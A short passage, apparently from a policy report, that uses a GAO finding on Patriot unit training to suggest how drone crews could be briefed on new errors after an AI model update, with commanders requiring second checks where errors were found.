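Units may not have a week to spare. Army officials told GAO that Patriot units deployed too often to fully prepare operators for every task before they left. The Army responded by putting the most important training first and leaving some of the rest until after deployment. A drone unit could do the same with model updates by telling crews about the most dangerous new error before their next mission and covering the others later. Until crews have covered them all, the commander could require a second check wherever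 the comparison found new errors, such as under trees, and let crews use the new version normally elsewhere.
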